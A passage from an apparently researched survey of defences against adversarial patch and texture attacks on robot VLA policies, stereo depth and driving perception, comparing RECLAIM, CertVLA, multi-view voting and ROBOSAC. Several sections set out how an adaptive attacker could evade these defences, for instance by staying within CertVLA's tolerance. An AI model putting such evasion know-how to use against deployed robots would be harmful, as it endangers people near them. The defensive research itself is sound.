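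3. It makes such a full decision only every 20 steps. In between, it keeps the chosen edit unless the arm moves into the region or the policy's output becomes unusable. It remembers up to three regions for 120 steps and tests them again alongside new candidates.

Zhu and colleagues left OpenVLA unchanged and tested it on all 40 LIBERO tasks, using 80 rollouts without a patch and 240 with each kind of patch. The table gives success rates. The team that designed UADA also designed UPA, which disrupts the direction of movement.

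| Condition | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, all suites | 68.75% | 67.50% |
| No patch, Long suite only | 50.00% | 30.00% |
| Harmless grey square | 67.92% | 59.17% |
| UADA patch | 0.00% | 52.92% |
| EDPA patch | 3.33% | 53.75% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0.00% | 54.58% |
| UPA patch | 8.75% | 38.33% |

PAD raised success under UADA to 40.83%. Zhu and colleagues tested APEX only on the Object and Goal suites, where it reached 41.67% and 53.33%, compared with 70.00% and 65.00% for RECLAIM. On NORA, a different VLA, RECLAIM raised success under UADA only slightly, from 37.08% to 40.12%.

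Without a patch, successes on the Long suite fell from 10 to 6 in 20 rollouts when RECLAIM was used, which could be chance. But they also fell from 32 to 17 out of 60 with the grey square, and from 26 to 11 with a scrambled, harmless version of the UADA patch, so RECLAIM does seem to disrupt long tasks. Across all suites, it lowered the success rate by 8.75 percentage points when the only unusual thing in view was a grey square.

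RECLAIM's performance depends mostly on its trial edits and its memory. Success under UADA fell to 7.08% when RECLAIM greyed out every suspicious region without testing it, and to 4.17% when it made a fresh decision at every step, perhaps because the constantly changing edits confused the policy. Ignoring the position of the arm lowered success only to 50.42%, or six fewer successful rollouts out of 240.

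On RTX 4090 graphics processors, RECLAIM raised the average time per step from 265 to 549 milliseconds. PAD took 2.4 seconds even after Zhu and colleagues sped it up, and APEX took 6.3 seconds. With RECLAIM, most steps take about as long as they do without the defence, but each full decision takes about 5.9 seconds. A simulator can pause while the software decides, but a real object may roll away in that time.

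### What an attacker who knows RECLAIM would need

Zhu and colleagues made all their patches without knowledge of RECLAIM. To defeat it, an adaptive attacker would need a patch that still causes harmful movements after the defence has run, either because RECLAIM doesn't edit the patch or because the patch still works after the edit.

A patch could avoid being edited out by drawing less attention, or by drawing attention to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts it. *Jujutsu* (2021), a defence for classifiers that also looks for influential regions, was tested against a patch optimised to manipulate the map of those regions. Evading a defence this way may make a patch less effective, as Wang, Xu and Li found when they adapted attacks to their own detector. But their finding may not apply to RECLAIM, because their detector relies on joint sensors, which a patch can't change. RECLAIM uses joint readings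 only to discount the arm, and judges its edits by the policy's attention and confidence, which a patch can influence.

A patch could also survive an edit that covers only part of it, and RECLAIM's edits covered about 79% of the patch on average. *Jujutsu* describes an attack for this case too, which optimises the patch to work with 50% or 75% of it hidden. Using two separate patches might be simpler, since RECLAIM edits one region at a time. An attacker could use one as a decoy, or try to make the target object look like the most suspicious region.

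RECLAIM's choice among edits has no smooth gradient, but an attacker could run RECLAIM, record which regions it edits, optimise the patch with those edits held fixed, and repeat. The patch would still have to work from changing viewpoints and through a whole rollout, but it would not have to defeat every edit, because one failure at the grasp can be enough.

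## Covering every possible patch position with masks

A defence that searches for a patch fails if it misses one. A defender can avoid searching by making many copies of the camera image and hiding a different region in each. If the regions overlap enough, at least one copy contains no part of the patch, wherever the attacker put it, but the defender doesn't know which copy that is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this problem for image classifiers by adding a second mask. It also gives a condition under which no pattern inside the patch can change the label, whereas randomised smoothing offers such a guarantee only for faint changes to the image.

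### How closely the masks must overlap

Suppose the patch fits into a square $P$ pixels wide. The masks are squares $M$ pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart. The masks cover every possible patch position if

$$P \le M - s + 1 .$$

In a single row of pixels, the first mask hides pixels 0 to $M-1$. A patch that extends past its right edge reaches at least pixel $M$, so it starts at pixel $M-P+1$ or later. The next mask starts at pixel $s$, and it covers the start of every such patch if $s \le M-P+1$, which is the same condition.

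For an image 224 pixels wide, masks of 75 pixels and a patch of at most 38, the masks can start up to 38 pixels apart. They start at pixels 0, 38, 76, 114 and 149, and the last one ends at the edge of the image. Five positions across and five down make 25 masks, each hiding about 11% of the picture. No mask would fully cover a 39-pixel patch starting at pixel 37, because the first mask would miss the patch's last pixel and the second would miss its first.

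### Two masks for a label

PatchCleanser runs the classifier on every masked copy. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority, keeps the first mask in place and adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If a minority label stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

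This procedure always gives the correct label if the masks cover every patch position and the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because at least one mask removes the patch and restores the correct label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch. A wrong majority label can't be the final output, because the correct label would then be a minority label that passes the second round.

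A defender can check the condition on any photograph whose correct label is known. Xiang and colleagues did this for ImageNet with 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image. Their best classifier was guaranteed to label 62.1% of the test images correctly. It labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence.

Checking pairs of masks is slow, so Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round in which exactly $k$ masks cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked copies disagree and one appears exactly $k$ times, the method outputs that label. They report 75.5% certified accuracy for the same type of classifier and the same patch size. But their formula gives 1,176 masks for the settings in this test, hardly fewer than the 1,332 masked images that PatchCleanser needs at worst. The voting rule also looks open to manipulation.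 The patch stays visible in most copies, so an attacker might make a wrong label appear exactly $k$ times as well. The paper's theorems concern how many masks cover the patch and don't rule this out.

### Comparing movements instead of labels

Masked copies, like noisy ones, rarely lead a robot policy to exactly the same movement, so the two-mask rule needs a definition of "close enough". The guarantee also has to cover a whole rollout, not just one image.

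Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapted the two-mask idea to VLAs. Several of them had also designed the UPA-RFAS attack. Many VLAs output a short series of movements at each decision, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out the first $h$ of them. CertVLA measures the distance between two chunks $A$ and $B$ as

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{7h}\sum_{k=1}^{7h}\frac{|a_k-b_k|}{w_k} ,$$

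where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the corresponding values in the two chunks, with the usual seven values for each of the $h$ movements, and $w_k$ is the largest error possible from $b_k$. If a value can range from −1 to 1 and $B$ has 0.2, the farthest end is 1.2 away. A value of 0.5 in $A$ then contributes 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 to the average. A distance of 0 means identical chunks, and 1 means that every value is as wrong as it can be.

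Some masks naturally change the movement more than others. Hiding the cup may change it a lot, while hiding a corner of the table may barely change it. Lu and colleagues therefore run the policy on clean episodes and record, for every pair of masks $i$ and $j$, how far the movement shifts when mask $j$ is added to mask $i$. They use the 95th percentile of these distances as the pair's scale, $Q_{i,j}$. If $Q_{i,j}$ is 0.02 for a pair in the corner and 0.10 for a pair over the cup, dividing a distance of 0.05 by the scale gives 2.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

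A separate set of clean episodes determines how much disagreement to accept. Each episode gets the score

$$S = \max_{q}\,\min_{i}\,\max_{j}\;\frac{d(A_{q,i,j},A_{q,i})}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon} ,$$

where $A_{q,i}$ is the chunk predicted at decision $q$ with mask $i$, $A_{q,i,j}$ is the chunk with both masks, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Reading from the right, the formula finds the worst disagreement for each first mask, picks the first mask with the smallest worst disagreement, and then takes the hardest decision of the episode.

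The threshold $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ scores. With 99 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 90th smallest. A new clean episode then stays within the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided it comes from the same conditions as the calibration episodes.

On the running robot, CertVLA applies the first masks in a fixed order. The prediction under each one is an anchor. CertVLA compares the anchor with the prediction under each of the second masks and rejects the anchor as soon as one scaled distance exceeds $\tau$. The robot carries out the first anchor that passes every comparison, so it acts on an image with one mask, not two. If no anchor passes, the robot still carries out the rejected anchor with the lowest score so far, but the whole rollout loses its certificate.

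### What the proof establishes

The proof for a single decision is short:

1. The patch fits within the size limit, so some mask $j^*$ covers it completely.
2. The accepted anchor passed the comparison with every second mask, including $j^*$.
3. With $j^*$ in place, no pixel of the patch remains. The policy receives exactly the image it would have received from the same scene without a patch, so it makes the same prediction.
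4. The robot's movement is therefore within $\tau(Q_{i,j^*}+\epsilon)$ of a prediction that the attacker could not influence.

The defender does not need to know which mask was $j^*$. The argument also holds if the patch moves between decisions, and against an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. Step 3 requires the policy to give the same output for the same image, so a policy like π0, which starts from random numbers, must use the same random numbers for every masked copy.

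If every decision passes, every action in the rollout has this guarantee. But "without a patch" refers to the scene the robot has reached. If small deviations have already brought the gripper to the wrong side of the cup, the certificate compares its next movement with a clean prediction from there, not with the path it would have taken without an attack. The clean prediction can also be bad, because two masks may hide what the robot needs to see.

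Lu and colleagues must therefore also assume that a rollout completes the task whenever each of its movements stays within the tolerance of some clean two-mask prediction. The corresponding condition for a classifier can be verified with a finite number of checks on one photograph, but the condition for a robot covers every path that small deviations could produce, and nobody can try them all. Their tests with random masks are useful evidence of how well the policies cope with hidden regions, but they don't cover deviations that an attacker has chosen.

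### Steering within the tolerance

The anchor that CertVLA accepts may leave the patch visible, so an attacker can still influence the movement if the predictions with and without the patch stay close enough. Because CertVLA accepts the first anchor that passes, an attacker would have the most chances to do this with a patch in a corner that only the last masks cover.

Because the distance is an average, an attacker can concentrate the error in a few values. Suppose each chunk has eight movements of seven values, and the tolerance is a hypothetical 0.02. Fully reversing the gripper command in one movement adds only 1/56, or about 0.018, to the distance, so the gripper could open during one of the eight movements and the decision would still pass.

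The attacker could instead put the whole error into one direction of travel, where it could reach 7 × 0.02 = 14% of the largest possible error. If the largest error moves the gripper 1 cm off course, this is 1.4 mm per movement, or 28 cm over 200 movements if nothing corrects it. A working policy does correct it. If $b$ is the push at each movement and the policy removes a share $c$ of the existing error, the error follows

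$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + b ,$$

and settles at $b/c$. With $b$ = 1.4 mm and $c$ = 10%, the gripper ends up 14 mm off, which may be harmless above a wide bowl but not at the handle of a cup.

It is unknown how much of this an attacker could achieve, because one patch has to pass the comparisons with all the second masks at every decision. The main tests of CertVLA use existing attacks, which are designed to push the robot as far off course as possible, not to stay within a tolerance.

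There is some evidence that the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT with an EDPA patch for five chunks, or two seconds, and then removed the patch. On the Long suite, the robot could still complete the task in 36.2% of episodes. When they used random errors of the same size instead of the patch, it could do so in 89.9% of episodes, or 87.0% if the random error kept the same direction throughout. Their patch could cause much larger errors than CertVLA would accept, so these figures don't measure the danger within CertVLA's tolerance. But CertVLA limits only the size of the deviation, and an attacker can choose its direction and timing.

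### Defended success and certified success

Lu and colleagues report two success rates in LIBERO. Defended success is the share of rollouts that complete the task with the defence running. Certified success also requires every decision in the rollout to pass the check. The table averages both rates over the four suites.

| Policy | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
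|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

Under patch attacks, every successful rollout of OpenVLA-OFT was also certified. For π0, the gap between success and certification was widest on the Spatial suite, where 82% of rollouts succeeded but only 36% were certified. The uncertified rollouts were mostly good movements that the check could not confirm.

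Certified success here is a weaker claim than PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. The 62.1% for ImageNet is a lower bound that holds for every patch within the size limit, whereas the 94% for OpenVLA-OFT is the share of rollouts that passed under particular attacks. Another patch might make more decisions fail the check, and the robot would then carry out uncertified movements.

The size of the benefit depends on the policy. Lu and colleagues found in their earlier attack study that undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 43.5% of rollouts under a patch optimised in simulation, so CertVLA's 94% looks like a large improvement. But undefended π0 succeeded in 86% of rollouts under that patch and in 83.5% under one optimised on real-world recordings. CertVLA's 83.5% for π0 is no better, although the two studies may have used different patches and settings.

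The 94% certified rate is also hard to reconcile with the calibration. Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for the main results, which puts $\tau$ at about the median score of the clean calibration episodes. Only about half of new clean rollouts should then pass, unless many scores are equal, and an attack should lower that share. Perhaps the calibration episodes were longer or harder than the tested ones. This wouldn't affect the proof, but the tolerance would be looser for the tested rollouts than $\alpha$ suggests.

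On a real Piper arm, π0.5 picked up and placed an object in 9 of 10 attempts without an attack and in 4 of 10 with a patch. With CertVLA, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the patch, and 3 of those successes had a certificate. An improvement from 4 to 6 in so few attempts could easily be chance.

### Time, hidden objects and rejected clean episodes

With $K$ masks, one decision can take up to $K + K^2$ calls to the policy, plus one on the original image, or 651 calls for 25 masks. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per call for OpenVLA, so the worst case takes nearly three minutes. If the first anchor passes, 27 calls are enough, but they still take about 7 seconds, so a rollout of 200 single movements would take 24 minutes. OpenVLA-OFT makes one decision for every eight movements, which at 20 movements per second leaves 0.4 seconds for each decision.

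Running the calls in parallel would save time. So would reusing results: if masks $i$ and $j$ use the same filling, they give the same image in either order, which cuts the 650 masked images to 325. Using fewer masks would also save time, but each would have to be larger. In the sensitivity tests, larger masks lowered both defended and certified success, particularly for OpenVLA-OFT.

Masks can hide the object that the robot is supposed to pick up. This was less of a problem in CertVLA's tests, which came from attack studies by Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, because both groups chose patch positions that did not cover objects. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that disrupts any task object it is placed with. Any mask that removes such a patch is likely to hide part of the object too.

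An altered texture is even harder to defend against, because the mask that removes the attack also removes the whole visible object. A policy that has learned where the cup usually stands may still predict the right movement in LIBERO, but it could fail on an unfamiliar table. On the Long suite, the two OpenVLA versions had success rates of only 37% and 40% under texture attacks with the defence in use.

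With $\alpha = 0.5$, up to half of all clean episodes can go uncertified. If an operator stops the robot whenever a check fails, it may stop in up to half of its ordinary tasks. A lower $\alpha$ means fewer interruptions, but it raises $\tau$ and lets an attacker steer the robot further.

### Attacks outside the size limit

The guarantee covers only patches up to the assumed size. The sensitivity tests include a limit of 38 pixels, which is too small for the 50-pixel patch common in VLA attack studies. The certified rates in the table hold only if the tests used a smaller patch or a larger limit. Covering a 50-pixel patch with 75-pixel masks takes 49 masks and up to 2,451 calls per decision.

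Attackers have good reason to use larger patches. When Lu and colleagues enlarged their patch from 3% to 10% of the image, the success rate of undefended OpenVLA-OFT fell from 79.75% to 20.75%. The limit also applies to the patch's size in the image, not its physical size. A sticker 38 pixels wide at one metre is about 76 pixels wide at half a metre, so it can exceed the limit in the view of a wrist camera as the gripper approaches.

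With two cameras, a patch usually appears in a different place in each image, and the proof requires a single masking step that removes it from both. Covering every combination of positions would take 25 × 25 = 625 paired masks and up to about 390,000 calls.

A single mask also cannot cover two separate patches, so Xiang and colleagues use combinations of masks. Their certified accuracy on a sample of ImageNet was 45.8% for two patches each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for one patch covering 2%. A robot using 25 masks would have 300 pairs to apply and would need up to about 90,000 model calls per decision. Long, thin patches need masks of other shapes. When the attacker could use any rectangle covering 1% of the image, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square of the same area.

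The guarantee covers a small spot of projected light if one mask can hide everything the spot changes. It does not cover a wide beam, or a spot whose reflection appears elsewhere on a shiny table. Even a small bright patch could fall outside the guarantee if the camera responds by darkening the whole picture, because the attacker would then also affect every pixel outside the mask.

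## Agreement between cameras, viewpoints and moments

A second camera, the same camera a moment later, or another robot across the room can give a robot new information about the scene, which masking or blurring an image cannot. If an attack misleads the model from one viewpoint but not from the others, the results disagree, and the robot can take a vote or raise an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the views fail independently.

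### What a vote among three views is worth

Suppose a robot has three views of an object. Each view misleads the model with probability $q$, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers are the same. A two-of-three vote then fails with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 .$$

If $q$ is 10%, the vote fails 2.8% of the time. If $q$ is 50%, the vote fails as often as a single view, and above 50% it fails more often.

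A single cause can also corrupt all three views at once. Let $c$ be the probability that this happens, and $r$ the probability that a view fails by itself when it doesn't. The vote then fails with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,(3r^2 - 2r^3) .$$

In the table, each view still fails 10% of the time. Only the share of those failures that have a common cause changes.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Failure rate of the vote |
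|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| A fifth | 3.9% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

If each view fails 10% of the time, a majority vote among five independent views fails only 0.9% of the time. But if half of each view's failures have a cause that affects every view at once, the vote will fail at least 5% of the time, however many views are added.

These calculations describe accidents better than attacks, because an attacker can look for a pattern that works from many viewpoints. A classifier labelled the 3D-printed turtle of Athalye and colleagues a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. If errors were independent between photographs, a majority vote among three would output "rifle" about 91% of the time, so voting would be less reliable than using a single photograph. An alarm that sounds whenever the three labels differ would do better, since all three would be "rifle" only 55% of the time.

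### A stop sign seen from a moving car

The idea that a vehicle's changing viewpoint protects it is nearly as old as physical attacks on perception. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an altered stop sign would mislead a car's detector only from a small range of distances. They expected the car to read the sign correctly in most other frames, so a majority vote over recent frames would be enough.

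They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks on YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed the pictures and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign.

| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| 20-step attack | 29% | 27% |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 34% | 33% |

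At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs at least as often as the unaltered ones. But it missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so a majority vote over such frames would have missed them too. Distance doesn't always weaken an attack. A coarser pattern, optimised against a different network, lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

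Lu, Sibai and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. They thought even this was probably an ordinary error caused by low resolution.

An important weakness of the attacks in these tests was that each pattern was computed for a single digital image, with no averaging over distances or angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues acknowledged that their attack also needlessly targeted parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with the stop sign. They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and suggested that if not, adversarial examples might be only a curiosity.

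Counterexamples appeared within months. The turtle misled a classifier from most angles, and the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues misled one in most video frames from a moving car, so a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong label. In December, three of the four researchers who had made the original argument extended the result from classifiers to detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that misled YOLO and a second standard detector, although this took large, visible alterations.

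### An outside camera and a wrist camera

Many robot arms have one camera that overlooks the table and another on the wrist. A small sticker may be prominent in one image and barely visible in the other, so comparing the two might help detect an attack. A VLA such as π0 has no step that checks whether the images agree. It takes both images, the instruction and the joint readings, and produces one series of movements.

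The gripper patch of Tae and Lee made π0 fail nearly every task, although it altered only the wrist image and left the outside image, the joint readings and the instruction unchanged. The attack on π0.5 required a larger patch, 64 pixels wide or about 8% of the wrist image, which made the model fail 99.3% of its tasks. A patch of random colours made π0 fail only 3.7% of its tasks and π0.5 only 6.5%, so covering part of the wrist image isn't enough to explain the failures.

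In five sample rollouts with π0, the gripper closed after about four steps on average, compared with about 46 without the patch. It closed on nothing, and the arm's closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. Tae and Lee also measured how the model's attention for the word "bowl" was spread over the wrist image. The area under the patch received 28% to 33% of that attention, compared with 1.7% without the patch.

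A separate detector on the outside camera could catch this failure by measuring the distance from the gripper to the bowl and stopping the arm if the gripper closes too early. An attacker who knew about this check could look for a patch that lets the arm approach normally and then makes it miss the handle by two centimetres. That is probably harder, though Tae and Lee had no reason to try it. They ran all their tests in simulation and pasted the patch into the same place in every wrist image.

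Another option is to predict the movement from each camera separately and compare the results, but this needs a policy that works reasonably well with one camera. *PerturBot* (2026) describes training that might make a policy less dependent on any one view. An image generator adds plausible distracting objects to π0.5's wrist images, while the head camera's image, the joint readings and the correct movement stay as recorded. The policy can then learn to keep its movement the same when something appears only in the wrist images. The tests used ordinary objects as distractors, so they don't show how well the policy would resist an optimised patch.

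A robot could also compare two models instead of two cameras. A 64-pixel patch that Tae and Lee optimised on π0 broke 8.9% of the tasks when used against π0.5, and one optimised on π0.5 broke 24.7% when used against π0. A patch made for one model therefore usually leaves the other working, so the two would disagree. With only two models, the robot can't tell which one is wrong, and an attacker who knows about both can optimise one patch against them.

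These defences help little if the attacker alters the object itself, as in Tex3D, because the altered surface appears in every camera's view of the object.

### Two cameras that measure depth together

A stereo pair is two cameras mounted side by side, like a pair of eyes. Drones, cars and mobile robots use them to measure distance. A point in the scene appears slightly further to the left in the right-hand image, and the size of this shift, the disparity $d$, gives the distance:

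$$Z = \frac{fB}{d} ,$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With $f = 1000$ and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a shift of 30 pixels means that the point is 10 metres away.

The software has to find out which points in the two images belong together. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as a search for the shift with the lowest matching cost,

$$d^{*}(x) = \arg\min_{d}\, C(x,d) ,$$

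where $C(x,d)$ measures how much pixel $x$ in the left image differs from pixel $x-d$ in the right one. If the surface has stripes that repeat every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns) \quad \text{for any whole number } n .$$

In the example, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels fit almost equally well at shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres.

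A false match can even fit better than the true one. Suppose the true shift is 30.5 pixels, the stripes repeat every 10.5 pixels, and a simple matcher tries only whole-pixel shifts. The stripes are half a pixel out of line at 30 and 31, but line up exactly at 20. The matcher then places an obstacle at 15 metres when it is 9.8 metres away.

Both cameras record the stripes correctly in this example. The error arises only when the software compares their images, so a vote can't help.

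In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) turned this ambiguity into an attack. They trace the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. They could control a real obstacle's apparent distance by choosing the pattern, without adversarial machine learning. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks and a second commercial camera were also vulnerable.

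*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (University of Florida, 2026), a university news release, describes a driving test in which a pattern that appeared for half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. The researchers projected something like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. The release also says that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

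Existing defences failed against this attack, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed one that uses the similarity scores of the candidate matches. One shift fits clearly better than the rest on an ordinary surface, but several fit about equally well on a repeated pattern, so the software can detect the pattern and suppress the false depth. For the neural networks, they modified the models to respond differently to repeated patterns.

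This repair has the advantage of addressing the cause, not just one set of patterns. But recognising that a match is ambiguous doesn't always reveal which distance is right. If the software leaves the depth blank, the rest of the robot has to treat the blank area as a possible obstacle, or an attacker could use stripes to hide one.

The pattern's minimum size depends on its design. *DepthVanish* found that repeating a pattern inside a small patch hardly worked. The software estimated that a patch 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. Leaving carefully chosen gaps between the stripes made small patches effective. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also settled on repeated blocks, together with sharp edges and a dense pattern of holes. It tested such patches on a ground vehicle with two cameras 0.3 metres apart.

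An attacker can also optimise a pattern for both cameras at once. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an entire vehicle with a texture, and computes how it will look from each of the two camera positions during the optimisation. The vehicle then blended into the background of the depth map, whereas the texture had little effect when this step was left out. In a simulation with Apollo, an open-source driving system, the car normally slowed down behind the vehicle ahead and changed lanes. When that vehicle had the texture, the car kept its speed and drove into it.

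Light can have a similar effect from a distance. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two lights at the stereo cameras that drones and vehicles use to avoid obstacles, and the matching software detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

### Agreement over time

Comparing successive frames needs no extra camera, but neighbouring frames are far from independent. Suppose a sign misleads a detector between 15 and 5 metres away, and the car approaches at 10 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 frames per second. The detector is then wrong for about 30 frames, and a majority vote over the last 15 frames starts giving the wrong answer at the eighth. To stay correct throughout the attack, the vote would have to cover at least 60 frames, and the car would then take about a second, or ten metres, to accept a genuine new sign.

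Commercial systems often use a simpler rule, storing a sign once they detect it and keeping it until the car has passed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), a study of commercial cars presented at the security conference NDSS, gives this as a likely reason why academic attacks did much worse on these systems than expected. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one car, but they didn't generalise to others.

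When a car stores the signs it detects, an attacker will find it harder to hide a real sign but easier to plant a false one. Suppose the car sees a sign in 20 frames and the detector's errors are independent between frames. If an attack hides a real sign in 95% of frames, the detector has a 36% chance of missing it in all 20. But if a pattern is mistaken for a speed-limit sign in 5% of frames, the car has a 64% chance of storing it at least once. A designer has to decide which error is more dangerous, and the answer is different for a stop sign and a speed limit.

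*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) compares everything the detector finds in two frames and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack. A patch that causes the same error in every frame produces no such difference. The paper also reports that object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, makes attacks on self-driving cars harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a defence that can detect a steady error. A detector draws a box around each object and labels it, and a tracker follows the box. PercepGuard judges from the box's movement and shape what kind of object it probably contains, and raises an alarm if this doesn't fit the label. A patch may change a car's label to "person", but the box is still wide and still moves at 50 kilometres per hour. In real-world tests with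 patches shown on screens and by projectors, PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks on average.

An adaptive attacker has to both change the label and make the box move like a person. Man and colleagues made this harder by including the robot vehicle's own speed in the check. They report that PercepGuard then detected 99% of adaptive attacks and raised false alarms in 5% of cases without an attack.

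The check still relies on the tracker. In a tracker hijacking attack, altering a few frames is enough to pull the tracked path away from the real object for a long time. An attacker might use this to give a mislabelled object a matching path. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with PercepGuard, therefore also checks the parts of a tracked object. The team found that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than earlier tracker attacks did. This is a big obstacle for an attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous, but perhaps a smaller one for an attacker with a printed patch, because the patch can use any colours.

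In LIBERO, π0 controls a robot arm by carrying out the first five movements of each action chunk and then predicting a new chunk. If the two chunks overlap, the robot can compare its old and new plans for the same moment. A patch that suddenly comes into view might make these plans differ noticeably. The gripper patch is in view from the first frame, so each wrong plan would probably agree with the one before.

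### Moving to look again

A robot can move its camera to get a better view instead of waiting for one. As the camera moves, a patch on a flat surface changes shape in the image and shifts relative to objects at other distances. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, the patch appears half as wide as it does from the front. The robot may also find a position where it can see the object but not the patch.

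Embodied Active Defense (EAD) (ICLR 2024) trains a model to choose these movements. One network interprets the current image and keeps a running summary of the images so far. Another uses the summary to choose where the camera moves next. EAD trains the two together to give a correct and confident answer after each movement. The training uses patches prepared in advance instead of attacks on the current model, which keeps the defence from specialising in one attack.

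In tests on face recognition and on object detection in simulated scenes, EAD reportedly cut the average success rate of attacks it had not seen in training by 95%. It also kept most of its benefit against patches optimised over many of the viewpoints it might choose. This attack is adaptive, but it optimises the patch for all those viewpoints at once. Because a patch can influence the camera's movement as well as the final output, a stronger attack would predict which views a particular patch leads EAD to choose and optimise for those.

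EAD mostly learns to pick the movement that helps most at the next step. Rein-EAD, a 2025 successor, uses reinforcement learning to reward movements for their benefit over several steps, so it can choose a movement that gives a poor view now but leads to a better view later.

Moving the camera works only if the patch doesn't move with it, and Tae and Lee's gripper patch moves with the wrist camera. Looking again takes time, which a robot sorting parts may have but a car approaching a junction doesn't. A robot arm also has to interrupt its task to look from the side with its wrist camera.

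### Several robots that share what they see

Cars at a junction can share sensor data to see around obstacles that block a single car's view. However, a hostile member of the group can then send the others false data without altering the scene itself.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, propose that each vehicle should check its teammates against its own perception. Their method, ROBOSAC, works as follows:

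1. The vehicle detects objects using only its own sensor.
2. It draws a few teammates at random, merges their messages with its own data, and detects objects again.
3. If the two results are similar enough, it accepts the merged one. If not, it draws again.
4. If it runs out of attempts, it uses its own result.

If a share $\eta$ of the teammates are attackers and the vehicle draws $s$ of them each time, the chance of at least one draw without an attacker in $N$ attempts is

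$$p = 1 - \big[1 - (1-\eta)^s\big]^N .$$

For one attacker among five teammates and draws of three, the formula gives a chance of just over 99% that at least one of seven draws contains no attacker. But it treats each choice as independent, as if the vehicle could draw the same teammate twice. The real chance that three different teammates include no attacker is 40%, not the formula's 51%. The error grows with larger draws. For draws of four, the formula gives 99% after nine attempts, while the exact figure is 87%, and Li, Fang and colleagues measured 89%.

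ROBOSAC was tested on simulated recordings of six vehicles at a junction, with one attacker among the five teammates. The table shows the detection score, out of 100.

| What the vehicle used | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own sensor only | 63.5 |
| Teammates' messages, no defence | 39.7 |
| ROBOSAC, one attempt | 69.8 |
| ROBOSAC, up to seven attempts | 77.3 |
| Three teammates known to be honest | 78.0 |

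Without a defence, sharing information under attack was much worse than not sharing. ROBOSAC recovered nearly all the benefit of three honest teammates. Each attempt takes 27 milliseconds, so about seven fit in the 200 milliseconds between sensor readings, and the vehicle usually needed only two or three.

A faster version compares the merged result with the previous frame's result instead of the vehicle's own current detection. It processed 19.2 frames per second instead of 14.2, but its success rate in finding three honest teammates fell from 98% to 85%. It may also be easier to exploit, because an attacker who gets through once corrupts the result used to check the next frame.

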